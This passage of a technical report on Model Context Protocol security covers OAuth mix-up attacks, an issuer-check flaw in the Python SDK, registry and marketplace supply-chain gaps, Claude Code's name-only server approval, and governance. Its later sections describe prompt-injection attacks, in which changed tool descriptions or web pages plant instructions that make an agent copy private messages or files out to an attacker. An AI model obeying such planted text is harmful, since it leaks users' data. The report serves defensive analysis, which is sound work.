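5. The client's record still shows a login with the attacker's server, so the client sends the code and the PKCE secret there. This is the message that goes to the wrong party.
6. The attacker exchanges them at the payroll company's token endpoint for a token that opens Alice's payslips.

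Alice might wonder why a weather service needs her payroll login. Lauber, a Microsoft product manager who led the MCP working group on the attack, describes a version without that clue in *Mix Up Attacks in MCP*. In this version, an honest MCP server offers a choice of authorization servers, one of which is hostile and has a lookalike name. The hostile server steals the code, obtains a token and passes it to the client. The client then works normally, and the user sees the data she expected.

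Another of MCP's safeguards doesn't stop the attack. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, says that since June 2025 clients have had to state which MCP server they want a token for. That keeps a token for one server from working at another. But the attacker writes the request in step 2 and can ask for a token that works at the payroll company.

### The 2016 analysis and RFC 9207

In January 2016, Daniel Fett, Ralf Küsters and Guido Schmitz, then at the University of Trier, described the mix-up attack in *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0*. The IETF had published OAuth 2.0 in October 2012 and a long list of threats to it a few months later, but neither document covered this attack.

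The researchers built a mathematical model of the web, with browsers, windows, redirects, cookies and scripts. In the model, a client could deal with many authorization servers, any of which might be malicious. While trying to prove by hand that an attacker could never access an honest user's data, the researchers found four attacks, including the mix-up. In step 4, the response did not identify the server that sent it, so the client had to rely on its own record of where the login began. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum found a closely related attack at about the same time.

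Fett, Küsters and Schmitz proposed that the authorization server add its identity to the response and that the client check it against the server it expected. With this and their other repairs in the model, they completed the proof. Their analysis came more than three years after the protocol was published, when thousands of services already used it, whereas analysts of TLS 1.3 were able to test the design before its release.

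The IETF's OAuth group drafted a similar remedy in 2016 but let the draft expire. In March 2022 it published RFC 9207, which Fett co-authored. Under this standard, the authorization server adds an `iss` (issuer) parameter to its response. In Alice's case, the response in step 4 would contain `https://login.payroll.example`, while the client's record would contain `https://login.weather.example`. The two don't match, so the client stops before sending the code.

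Clients could already use another defence, which is to have a different return address for each authorization server. If the attacker's redirect contains the return address for weather logins, the payroll company's server refuses it because the client never registered that address there. If it contains the address for payroll logins, the code arrives at an address where the client isn't expecting one, and the login fails. This requires no change to the authorization server, but every client's developer has to set it up.

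### Why MCP is more exposed

The developer of a typical web application chooses a few login services, such as Google and Apple, and registers with each in advance. An attacker who wants to control one of these services has to compromise a large company or persuade the developer to add the attacker's own service.

An MCP user can add a server by typing its address, and that server specifies its own authorization server. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that a client can find and use an unfamiliar authorization server after just two downloads, with no configuration file or manually pasted secret. An attacker can get their own authorization server added to the client's set in the same way. Lauber adds that each client deals with more authorization servers than a web application does, and that AI has made phishing more common. These points are evidence that attackers have an opportunity to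 carry out mix-up attacks. They don't measure how many MCP users have suffered one, and a successful attack would be hard to notice.

MCP also makes separate return addresses difficult. Its preferred way for clients to identify themselves is now a Client ID Metadata Document, a file on the client developer's website that lists the client's name and return addresses. Every authorization server reads the same file, and the developer can't list a separate address for each server users may add later. The same client ID also works with every authorization server, so in step 1 the attacker's server receives the ID it needs in step 2. Dynamic Client Registration, which MCP deprecated in July 2026, would allow a different address for each server.

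OAuth specialists were debating whether `iss` should be compulsory in OAuth 2.1, the draft revision on which MCP builds. Supporters argued that authorization servers would only have to return a constant value, and that their developers usually understand OAuth better than client developers do. The main objection was that a client can check `iss` only if it has a trustworthy record of the expected value, and many clients outside MCP don't use metadata. Some automation platforms also connect to more than a thousand services and would have to wait for each one to send `iss`, whereas separate return addresses would protect all those connections at once. MCP already required metadata, which made a compulsory rule easier to adopt there, and even the specialist who raised these objections supported one. IETF's *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security BCP* (2025), a revision of the general guidance, was also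 in draft that December.

### SEP-2468 and SEP-2352

MCP's public record of the problem was GitHub issue 1721, "Make RFC 9207 issuer validation mandatory", which was open by 18 December 2025. A formal proposal, SEP-2468, followed on 25 March 2026 in Lauber's *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses* (2026). The title uses "recommend" because many authorization servers don't yet send `iss`, and a client that required it would lock out their users. Under the proposal, authorization servers SHOULD send the parameter, and clients MUST check it when it is present.

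An authorization server that sends `iss` also has to announce this in its metadata. The final specification gives the client four cases:

| Metadata announces `iss` | Response contains `iss` | What the client does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Compares it with the recorded issuer |
| Yes | No | Rejects the response |
| No | Yes | Compares it with the recorded issuer |
| No | No | Proceeds |

The comparison is exact, so an extra trailing slash counts as a mismatch. For the third case, RFC 9207 recommends that clients discard the response, but it allows local policy to differ. Lauber chose to compare the values instead because servers often start sending `iss` before their operators update the metadata, and rejecting a matching value would block legitimate logins without stopping an attack.

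The last row leaves a gap because in a mix-up attack the client reads the attacker's metadata, which needn't announce support for `iss`. If the payroll company's server doesn't send `iss`, the client proceeds and the attack still works. Alice's protection depends on the payroll company, and she can't tell from its login page whether it sends `iss`. DeCock (2026), in *Hardening OAuth in the newest 2026-07-28 MCP Release Candidate*, notes that his company's authorization server sends it by default. Model Context Protocol's current draft only recommends sending it, though the maintainers expect to make it compulsory in a later version.

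SEP-2352, in the same release, covers the credentials that a client uses to identify itself. Many clients have a client secret, which works like a password for the program. If an MCP server switches to a different authorization server, the client might send its old secret to the new one, which could belong to an attacker who has taken over the MCP server. MCP's registration rules require the client to record which authorization server issued its credentials and to use them only with that server. If the authorization server changes, the client must register again. If someone set up the credentials by hand, the client should show an error instead.

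DeCock calls this rule good hygiene, like not reusing passwords. The September flaw in the Python SDK suggests that the rule matters more than that, because the `iss` check never runs for programs that log in without a user.

### Checking the metadata and checking the response

Two checks involve the issuer. RFC 8414, the IETF's 2018 standard for authorization server metadata, requires a metadata check, so the file a client downloads for `https://login.weather.example` must name that address as the issuer. RFC 9207 adds a response check, in which the client compares the `iss` value that arrives with the authorization code against the issuer it recorded earlier.

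Belt's report to Anthropic, from early 2026, shows why a client needs both. In it, a hostile server supplies a metadata file that lists the real payroll login page as the authorization endpoint but the attacker's address as the token endpoint. The client opens the real page itself, so the server doesn't have to redirect anybody. Alice logs in, and the client sends her code to the attacker.

Whether a check stops this depends on which issuer the attacker writes in the file and whether the payroll company's server sends `iss`:

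| Issuer in the attacker's file | Payroll server sends `iss` | Metadata check alone | Response check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's | Yes | Misses | Stops it | Stop it |
| The attacker's | No | Misses | Misses | Miss |
| The payroll company's | Yes | Stops it | Misses | Stop it |
| The payroll company's | No | Stops it | Misses | Stop it |

In the third row, the attacker has copied the payroll company's issuer into the file. The client records that issuer and the genuine response contains the same one, so the response check passes. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* warns that this check gives no protection if the expected issuer came from an unvalidated source, as it does here.

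Belt listed three weaknesses in the Python SDK, starting with the missing metadata check, and quoted the rule this omission broke. Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate of issue 1721. That was reasonable as far as the attack was concerned, since in both cases an attacker obtained an authorization code. But issue 1721 was titled as a request to change the specification, while the SDK was already violating an existing standard. The SDK's developers could have fixed that violation without waiting for a SEP.

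The other two weaknesses on Belt's list are harder to fix. The SDK let an authorization server's endpoints be on any web domain, and Belt suggested requiring them to be on the same domain as the issuer. Google would fail that test, because its issuer is at accounts.google.com and its token endpoint is at oauth2.googleapis.com. The SDK also didn't check that the authorization server was related to the MCP server. But MCP deliberately lets the two belong to different organisations, so a client can't tell from their addresses whether the relationship is genuine.

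### The Python SDK flaw of September 2026

The security company Cycode reported a flaw of this kind in the Python SDK, and the maintainers published an advisory. According to The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026), versions 1.9.1 to 1.29.1 and 2.0.0 to 2.1.1 did not always check the metadata's issuer. A malicious MCP server could therefore obtain the client secret, the authorization code and the PKCE secret. Cycode carried out the whole exchange in a test and obtained a valid token from the real service. The client secret is the most useful of the three to an attacker because it keeps working until somebody changes it.

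One route without the check was an older way of finding the metadata. In the March 2025 version of MCP, a client looked for the metadata at the MCP server's own address. According to Descope, another login software company, the June 2025 version required a separate document that names the authorization server, and removed the default login addresses that clients used when they found no metadata. The SDK kept the older route so it could still connect to older servers. No document named an authorization server on that route, so the SDK had no expected issuer to compare with the name in the metadata file and accepted any name. An attacker could make the SDK use this route by running a server that behaved like an old one.

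Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0, released on 7 September, determine the expected issuer before they download any metadata and refuse a metadata file that names a different one. Installing either version adds the missing check for programs with a user present. Programs that run unattended need another step because they send their credentials straight to the token endpoint, with no login page, code or authorization response to check. The metadata check doesn't help them either if the attacker's MCP server names the attacker's own authorization server, because the issuer in the file then matches the expected one.

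Only the operator knows which authorization server the credentials belong to, so the operator has to specify it through the `issuer` setting in the SDK's two current components for unattended logins. The advisory warns that for these components "upgrading changes nothing until you also pass issuer=". Without it, the program still sends its credentials wherever the MCP server directs. A third, deprecated component has no such setting, so its users must switch to one of the other two.

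The maintainers presumably left the setting optional to avoid breaking existing programs. But they announced the change in version 1.30.0 through a type of warning that Python hides by default, so an operator could upgrade, see no message and remain exposed. The advisory rates the flaw 7.5 out of 10 for unattended programs, which an upgrade alone doesn't fix, and 6.5 where a person has to start the login.

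After upgrading, operators also have to do a one-time deletion of stored client registrations, because the SDK didn't tie the old ones to an issuer. Anyone whose client may have connected to an untrusted server should change that client's secret and revoke its tokens. The flaw doesn't affect local clients, clients that attach their own tokens, or MCP servers built with the SDK.

### Ten years from attack to repair

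| Date | Event | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| October 2012 | The IETF publishes OAuth 2.0 | A response doesn't identify its sender |
| January 2016 | Fett, Küsters and Schmitz publish the mix-up attack | No standard remedy |
| June 2018 | RFC 8414 requires the metadata check | The response check |
| March 2022 | RFC 9207 defines `iss` | Its use is optional |
| March 2025 | MCP adopts OAuth | MCP doesn't require the response check |
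| By 18 December 2025 | Issue 1721 is public | MCP's rules and SDKs are unchanged |
| Early 2026 | Anthropic closes Belt's report as a duplicate | The Python SDK lacks the metadata check |
| 25 March 2026 | Lauber's SEP-2468 begins | Sample code covers only Go and TypeScript |
| 28 July 2026 | MCP requires clients to check `iss` | Authorization servers needn't send it |
| 7 September 2026 | Python SDK fixes appear | Unattended programs need the `issuer` setting |

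MCP's rule against the attack came ten and a half years after the attack was published. MCP's designers are responsible for only the last 16 months of that delay, but RFC 9207 was already three years old when MCP adopted OAuth. The designers could have found the problem without a new analysis by comparing their design with the published attacks on OAuth and asking which ones a client with many servers would face.

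The specification changed fairly quickly once the issue was public. At least 97 days passed before the formal proposal and another 125 before the final text, or at least 222 in all. The Python fix came 41 days later. Belt probably sent his report before 19 February, when Anthropic's programme stopped accepting reports about MCP, so the SDK's maintainers could have had about 200 days' notice of the missing check. It is unclear whether the report reached them, because Anthropic ran the programme.

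Lauber's proposal nearly caught the bug. It restated the metadata rule from RFC 8414 and warned that clients that had not enforced it might stop working with misconfigured servers after an upgrade. This had already begun to happen with another SDK. On 12 June, pipada (2026), in *[Bug] OAuth metadata issuer mismatch for MCP OAuth endpoint*, reported that the official Go SDK refused to log in to Atlassian's MCP service. The service named an authorization server whose address ended in a long path, but the metadata gave only the domain as the issuer. The mistake seems to have been harmless, and a developer under pressure from users might well have relaxed the check.

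The complaint about Atlassian was also public evidence, 87 days before the Python fix, that one official SDK enforced the rule. Running the same bad metadata through the Python SDK would have shown that it did not. MCP's reporting policy asks maintainers to compare SDKs only when they handle a vulnerability report, and this complaint did not arrive as one.

A conformance test could make that comparison routine by serving metadata with the wrong issuer and failing any client that then sends its credentials. The test would have to cover every route to the metadata. MCP's discovery rules already require clients to try several addresses in turn, and a suite written only from the current specification would probably omit the route that MCP dropped in June 2025.

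## Checking that what runs is what was reviewed

MCP's official Python SDK has checked issuers properly since 7 September 2026, but only programs that load a version with the fix benefit. Reviewers read a specification and some source code, while users run packages built from that code, listed in a directory and launched from a configuration file. The software can change at any of these steps, by accident or through an attack.

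| Link | What could change | Available check | Who performs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Someone with a maintainer's account adds a bad rule | Public history of edits | Maintainers and outside readers |
| SDK package | The package contains code that the public source lacks | Hash, signature, record of the build | Package registry and the developer who installs it |
| Server package | A new release behaves differently | Version or hash pin | User or operator |
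| Registry listing | The entry points to someone else's package or a new address | Proof of ownership | The registry |
| User's approval | The configuration launches a different program | A new prompt after a change | The host, in some products |
| Tool description | The server sends the model different text | Comparison with the approved text | The host, if its developers built one |

The specification is the easiest part to check because MCP and A2A keep theirs in public repositories that record who merged each change. An SDK is harder to check because the package developers install is a separate file from the public source. In 2024, a maintainer of xz, a widely used compression library, added a build script to the release archive that activated a backdoor. The script wasn't in the repository, so someone who read only the repository would not have seen it.

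### Hashes, signatures and pins

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short value, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different value, and nobody has published a practical way to make a second file with the same value. If a reviewer publishes the hash of the package she examined, a user can compute the hash of his own download and compare the two. If they match, he has the same file. The comparison is worthless if an attacker could replace both the file and the published hash.

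A digital signature also identifies the publisher, who signs the file's hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature means that someone with the private key approved this exact file, though that person may have stolen the key or written malicious code. The user also needs a reliable way to learn whose public key it is. The package registries npm and PyPI can also carry a signed provenance statement linking a package to the source repository and build job that produced it, but an ordinary installation works without one.

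Pinning means telling the installer exactly what to fetch. With a version pin, the installer fetches release 1.4.2, for example, instead of the newest release, but the user still has to trust the package registry never to replace 1.4.2 with other code. A hash pin removes the need for that trust, because the installer rejects any file whose hash doesn't match. Developers also have to pin the packages a server depends on, usually in a lock file. Many MCP configurations use `npx`, a command that downloads and runs a package. If the configuration gives no version number, `npx` may run different code next month from what the user tried today.

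### What the official registry verifies

The MCP project runs an official registry, still in preview, where developers list their servers. The registry stores the servers' descriptions and locations but not their code, according to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*. The project expects marketplaces to copy the entries, add their own checks and ratings, and serve the result to host applications.

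The registry first checks that the publisher controls the server's name. Only the owner of the GitHub account `alice` can publish `io.github.alice/weather`, and only someone who controls example.com can publish `com.example/weather`. The registry then checks that the package contains the server's name. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types* requires the name in a field of an npm package, a line in the README of a PyPI package, or a label on a container image. Alice can't list Bob's package as hers, because Bob's package doesn't contain her server's name.

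The registry entry for an MCPB bundle, which packs a server into one file, must include the file's SHA-256 hash. The registry doesn't compare the hash with the file, but clients do so before installation. This check detects a file swapped after it was hashed, but not a malicious file that the publisher uploaded and hashed correctly.

The registry does not scan code either, leaving that to the package registries and marketplaces. Its maintainers remove malicious servers by hand when they learn of them. An attacker with a GitHub account and their own package can pass every ownership check.

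The check on container images also had a gap, described in the advisory text in Corgea's *MCP Registry*. To read an image's label, the registry contacted Docker Hub, which allowed it 100 anonymous requests every six hours. An attacker could use these up in about 33 seconds by submitting entries that were bound to fail. Docker Hub then refused further requests, and the registry accepted the next image without reading its label. A comment in the code shows that the developers chose this behavior so that busy periods wouldn't block publishers. The researcher who reported the gap in May 2026 demonstrated the attack on a local copy and rated its severity medium. The maintainers settled on low, because the false entry stayed under the attacker's own name and users still received the real owner's unaltered image. That's a fair rating for the direct harm, although an impostor could use a reputable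 image to make a listing look trustworthy.

### Nine of eleven marketplaces

OX Security, the company that disputed MCP's way of launching local programs, also tested eleven marketplaces by submitting a proof-of-concept package, and nine accepted it. The package ran only harmless commands, according to Tech Newsday, but a real attacker could have reached thousands of developers the same way.

The test measured screening at the point of entry, not how soon a marketplace would have removed a harmful package or how many people would have installed it first. The sample of eleven was also small, and an obscure directory counted as much as a popular one. Still, the nine acceptances show that a listing is poor evidence that anyone has reviewed the code. The host's developer may not have reviewed it either. In September 2025, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code stated that the company did not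 manage or audit any MCP servers.

OX Security advises installing servers only from verified sources, such as GitHub's MCP registry. This helps against lookalike names, but a verified name only identifies the publisher, who may be malicious or lose control of the account.

### Listings that change between versions

Developers can't edit a published entry in the official registry, according to Model Context Protocol, so they have to publish a new version to make changes. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) uses these versions to measure how much servers change. It covers all 21,643 servers in the registry in August 2026, of which 8,900 had more than one version.

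About half of those 8,900 (51.1%) had changed their description, packages or remote address. In 40.6%, the description or destination changed silently, meaning the identifiers stayed the same. Many silent changes are probably harmless rewording. The 370 servers that moved to a different host under the same name matter more, because a user's requests, and perhaps credentials, now go somewhere else. Some may only have changed hosting companies, but the registry's data can't distinguish that from a takeover.

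Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious finding in an automated scan of their code. Kraishan checked 294 of the scan's findings by hand, and only 56% were real. The association is a reason to inspect such servers sooner, but it doesn't show that the changes made them unsafe.

A marketplace that audits a server should record exactly what it examined. Based on 89 days of registry data, *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) proposes tying each audit to the content it covered and regularly rechecking the whole registry. Rechecking only the entries that have changed before would miss too many changes to the others.

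### An approval that survives a change

Some projects include a file called `.mcp.json`, which tells a coding tool such as Claude Code which MCP servers to start. Belt's *MCP Config Swap* examined how Claude Code stored a user's approval of these servers. Version 2.1.63 showed the user the command but saved only the server's name. In later sessions it checked that the name was approved but didn't recheck the server's command, arguments, environment variables or web address.

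Suppose Priya approves a server called `helper`, which starts with `node server.js`. Belt's proposed repair would store a hash of the whole configuration next to the name. The two kinds of approval then behave as follows (the hashes are invented and shortened):

| Day | What the project contains | Approval by name | Approval tied to a hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | `helper` runs `node server.js` | Stores `helper` | Stores `helper` and `a91c` |
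| Tuesday | No change | Starts | Hash is still `a91c`, so it starts |
| Wednesday | A colleague's commit makes `helper` run `node other.js` | Starts the new program | Hash is now `5e07`, so the approval lapses and Priya must decide again |
| Thursday | She refuses and restores the old command, but someone has edited `server.js` | Starts the edited program | Hash is `a91c` again, so it starts the edited program |

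Wednesday's row shows what the repair adds, and Thursday's shows that the hash covers the text of the configuration but not the program the text refers to. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* therefore proposes also hashing the files that a configuration refers to. That still wouldn't cover a package that `npx` downloads from outside the project, which needs to be pinned separately.

### Anthropic's reply

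Anthropic received at least three reports of this behaviour in 2026 and did not accept it as a vulnerability. Mindgard reported it in February, along with the same weakness in OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, and all three companies closed the reports. Anthropic told Belt that anyone who can change a project's `.mcp.json` already has significant trust within that project.

Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (August 2026) describes a case in which what runs isn't what was reviewed. The maintainer of an open-source project trusts his own folder. Months later a stranger proposes a change, and the maintainer switches to the stranger's branch to review it. When he opens Claude Code, it starts a server defined in that branch before he has typed anything or logged in. Anthropic replied that trusting a folder covers its configuration and anything later checked out into it,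 including other branches. It wrote, "Executing project configuration after a branch switch therefore does not cross a security boundary." It compared this with Workspace Trust in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor.

This makes some sense, because developers run a project's tests and build scripts all the time, and a malicious colleague could hide an attack in those too. OpenAI also argued that repeated prompts would tire users into approving everything.

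The comparison with VS Code is weaker than it looks. Workspace Trust works as Anthropic describes, but VS Code also requires users to confirm trust in an MCP server again when its configuration changes, according to Microsoft documentation quoted by Mindgard. Cursor, another coding tool, treated name-only approval as a vulnerability in 2025, with its own CVE number, and released a fix within 13 days. Asking again shouldn't cause serious prompt fatigue, because a project's server configuration may stay the same for months. Codex already asks for a second review of hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments, but Datadog Security Labs found that it starts local MCP servers without a second review.

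Code review doesn't prevent the problem in Immersive Labs' case, because opening the branch to review it starts the program. Maintainers can read the configuration on GitHub's website before switching branches, as Immersive Labs advises, but they have to know that the file can start programs. Anthropic has described its trust model accurately, but a hash check would still be an easy way to improve it.

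The accounts differ on when a new server needs approval. Anthropic's documentation describes a separate prompt for servers in `.mcp.json`, with exceptions for some sessions, whereas Immersive Labs saw a server start without any prompt. Adversa AI found that a project's own settings can enable its servers, which might explain some of the difference. It also found that the trust dialog never appears on automated build machines. Nobody is there to answer a prompt, so the run would have to stop if a hash had changed.

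### Tool descriptions at run time

A remote server can change what the model reads without changing any file on the user's machine. Suppose Priya approves a weather tool whose description reads "Returns the forecast for a city". A month later, the operator adds an instruction to the description to copy her recent messages into a field called `comment`. The server's address in her configuration hasn't changed, so the hash still matches. Her host requests the tool list, receives the new description and puts it in the model's context.

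Security researchers call this a rug pull, because the server becomes malicious after users have come to trust it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, notes that the protocol has no integrity check for tool definitions and that clients don't alert users when a definition changes. Clients can't detect these changes by checking the official registry, because none of the 72,606 version records in Kraishan's census contains a tool definition.

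A host could hash each tool's name, description and input schema at approval, then show the user any difference before the model sees it. The user would still have to notice a harmful line. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, tested seven MCP clients against descriptions with hidden instructions. Five didn't check the text before passing it to the model (static validation), and the specification doesn't require them to. The approval windows in Claude Desktop and Cline included every argument of a call, but users had to scroll sideways to read long ones, so stolen data in the `comment` field could easily be out of view.

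A server can also change its behaviour without changing its description. *ProbeID* (2026) tests a defence that sends a tool the same requests at intervals and compares the answers with those recorded when the user admitted it. In an experiment with a server that turned hostile, the check cut the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%. It refused only three of seven real changes on the registry side. For three of the four it accepted, the researchers had recorded just one test request, which left the tolerance so wide that no answer could fail.

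Users of a remote server never receive its package, so they have nothing to hash. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) lists remote attestation among the controls for missing integrity checks. The server's hardware typically signs a record of the software it loaded, but the user would still need a reviewed version to compare the record with. MCP's Security Interest Group has taken up changes made after approval, including whether to treat them as ordinary new versions, grounds for a new approval or security events.

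### Signed Agent Cards

In A2A, the text to protect is the Agent Card, which lists an agent's skills and address. A client that fetches the card over HTTPS can verify which website sent it. When the card comes from a directory or cache instead, a signature adds protection because the client can still check it against the publisher's key.

The specification recommends that clients verify a signature when one is present, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), but signing is still optional. An attacker who alters a signed card in a directory can therefore delete the signature too. A client detects the deletion only if it already expects that publisher's cards to be signed.

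The A2ABreak analysis pointed out that a valid signature shows who issued a card but not that its claims are true. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) adds that an authentic card can contain text written to push its agent up a ranking or to influence the model that reads it. A host should therefore treat even a signed card as outside text, like a web page, although the signature does let a deceived customer identify who is responsible.

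### Open servers and old versions

A fix to a specification or SDK doesn't protect a server whose operator hasn't adopted it. Measurements of authentication give some idea of how operators run their servers. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (May 2026), used two search engines for internet-connected machines to find servers. *Exposed by Design* (2026) combined eleven sources, including package registries and certificate records. Kraishan scanned source code without contacting any server.

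| Study | Date | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Published May 2026 | 7,973 live remote servers that answered an MCP handshake | 3,233 (40.55%) offered tools with no authentication |
| *Exposed by Design* | July 2026 | 414 audited servers, out of about 640 found | 380 (92%) had an authentication deficiency |
| Kraishan | August 2026 | Code of 14,353 servers from the official registry | 9.57% flagged for unauthenticated network access, or about 6.8% after allowing for false alarms |

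These figures measure different things. The registry includes local servers that never open a network address, which lowers Kraishan's share. The 92% in *Exposed by Design* refers to missing OAuth, not to servers open to anyone, since a server without OAuth may use another kind of login. The paper counts tools that need no credential separately. Zhou and colleagues' figure is the best guide to how many reachable servers accept anonymous calls. Most of the open servers they examined were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records from a system meant for internal use.

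Servers that require a login can also have security flaws. The same researchers tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each. They had to choose servers that let new clients register automatically and that outsiders could test, so the result may not hold for the other 2,309 OAuth servers in their sample.

There seems to be no comparable count of public MCP servers that run outdated software. TLS researchers could measure how many sites still accepted SSL version 2 because connecting to a site shows whether it does. Connecting to an MCP server similarly shows which protocol versions it accepts, but a patched SDK and an unpatched one can support the same version. Scans also need updating as the protocol changes. Zhou and colleagues included the session identifier header in their search terms. The July 2026 version of the protocol removed that header, so repeating the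 search would tend to find older servers and miss newer ones.

Pinning can lengthen the delay. A developer who pinned version 1.27.1 of the Python SDK is safe from a hijacked later release, but her server also keeps the flaw that let one user into another's session. Update tools can propose a new pin for each release and run the project's tests against it. Security fixes should go through that process before routine updates. The installed version also doesn't always show whether a program is repaired. Many unattended programs that upgraded in September still needed the `issuer` setting, but a survey of installed versions would have counted them as repaired.

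## Standards bodies, foundations and governments that set requirements

MCP's maintainers can fix the specification and the SDKs, but they can't make operators install the fixes. Other organisations can put pressure on the maintainers, operators, or companies that sell products built on the protocol. Most of these organisations can only advise, but the European Union can also impose fines.

### What the Agentic AI Foundation controls

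The Linux Foundation created the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 to hold projects from Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block. In its founding announcement, the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) described itself as neutral and open.

Companies pay for a say in how the Agentic AI Foundation is run. According to the foundation, a platinum member that already belongs to the Linux Foundation pays $350,000 and gets a guaranteed seat on the Governing Board. Gold members pay $200,000 and elect someone to a shared seat. Silver members pay between $5,000 and $75,000, depending on size. Approved universities, nonprofits and government bodies join free as non-voting associates. IT Brief New Zealand lists the US Army and the government of New South Wales among these associates.

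The foundation has only eight platinum places, and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took them all at the start. Nalley (2026), who chairs the board and works for AWS, explains in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* that each of the eight also has a representative on the Technical Committee, which sets the conditions for new projects and reviews applications. Anyone can watch the committee's meetings. The foundation also has working groups on security and identity, but they can only make proposals to the board and the committee.

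Membership doesn't buy a vote on MCP's text. The foundation controls admission, money and events, and leaves technical decisions to each project's maintainers.

### Who appoints MCP's maintainers

MCP has two Lead Maintainers, who appoint and remove the six other Core Maintainers. The Core Maintainers can nominate a colleague by majority vote, but the Lead Maintainers must approve the choice. The Lead Maintainers can also appoint someone without a nomination. Model Context Protocol's *Contributor Ladder* describes Lead Maintainer as a founding role held for life. If one leaves, the other picks the successor. The Core Maintainers choose only if no Lead Maintainer remains.

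A Lead Maintainer can veto any decision by the other maintainers, including a vote to accept a proposal. Other open-source projects have had a similar role, often called a "benevolent dictator for life". The role lets someone settle a deadlock quickly and keep the design coherent, but people who disagree have nobody in the project to appeal to.

Members serve as individuals, and no company has a reserved seat. In *Model Context Protocol Governance*, Soria Parra (2025) wrote that this rule is meant to put the protocol's integrity ahead of corporate interests, stop any one organisation from taking control of the project, and keep experienced people when they change jobs.

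Only a Lead Maintainer can propose a change to the governance rules. The proposal needs a written reason, exact wording, at least five days for comment and a recorded vote. Two-thirds of all Core Maintainers must approve it, which currently means six of the eight voters, since the Lead Maintainers vote too. LF Projects, the Linux Foundation company that holds MCP, must then approve it. In *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures*, Soria Parra (2025) rejected a 30-day comment period as excessive and argued that five days would cover at least one meeting. But the Core Maintainers meet every two weeks, so a comment period can open and close between meetings.

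An outsider who wants to limit the veto therefore has to persuade someone who holds it to propose the limit.

### Neutral ownership and Anthropic's influence

Four of the eight voters work for Anthropic, judging by affiliations published between January and April 2026. They are David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, the two Lead Maintainers, along with Peter Alexander and Paul Carleton. The other four are Caitie McCaffrey of Microsoft, Nick Cooper of OpenAI, Clare Liguori of AWS and Kurtis Van Gent of Google. These affiliations appear in Model Context Protocol (2026), Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026), Model Context Protocol's *January MCP Core Maintainer Update* and Nalley's post.

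A proposal needs five votes, so Anthropic's employees can't accept one without support from others, but they can block one by voting together. The other four voters could also block one, but they work for four competing companies and have less reason to vote together. Both people with the power to veto and appoint work for Anthropic, which is a larger imbalance than the one in voting.

Individual membership doesn't prevent this. If Google's maintainer took a job at Anthropic, he would keep his vote, and Anthropic's employees would have the five votes they need. A2A's original rules gave eight companies one seat each, which made corporate influence explicit but also capped it. MCP's rules have no cap, although the project asks the Core Maintainers to consider how well a candidate reflects the range of MCP's users.

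OpenAI and Anthropic jointly developed MCP Apps, an extension that lets tools display interactive pages inside a chat, and Nalley credits the foundation's neutral structure with making that possible. MCP's licence lets anyone copy the specification and develop a rival version. That gives the maintainers a reason to listen, though a rival would have to persuade developers to leave a protocol that the largest AI companies already support.

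MCP's holder can fairly be called neutral, but the people who decide what goes into the protocol are less independent than that word suggests. The voting figures do not show that Anthropic's employees have favoured their employer. The concern that they might is greatest for proposals that would burden products such as Claude Code, like a compulsory prompt before a local file leaves the machine. The Security Interest Group would most naturally advise on such a rule, and Delimarsky, who could veto it, also co-leads that group, according to the April announcement.

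### NIST's work on agents

NIST, the US standards agency, started its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. In *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the agency promises voluntary guidelines, support for open protocols, and research on agent identity and security. The launch notice, *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, also lists "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier" as an aim, which gives other countries a reason to want a say in the resulting standards.

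NIST first asked the public about threats to agents. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that agents bring new threats and that ordinary security practices need adapting to them. Respondents wanted the government to provide practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

Identity is the most developed area of this work. In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper that asked whether the center should build a demonstration applying existing identity standards to agents. The paper drew more than 600 responses. The project is still taking comments by email, and NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* replaces the usual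 fixed deadline with a rolling review. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US agencies have had to use for AI since a September 2026 executive order.

Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, published the project's first set of principles on 27 October. As Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them, the ten tenets ask that:

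- each agent have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it
- its access be minimal, temporary and revocable
- a person be involved when the stakes rise
- the rules on what an agent may do be separate from what it decides to try
- the agent be unable to alter the record of its actions

The tenet of separating rules from decisions applies to the web page attack, in which hidden text makes an agent read a private file and send it away. Software outside the language model would check the upload against a fixed policy, whatever the model had concluded from the page, though someone would still have to write that policy. NIST accepts that current standards and technology can't meet every tenet, and it plans demonstrations and a full practice guide.

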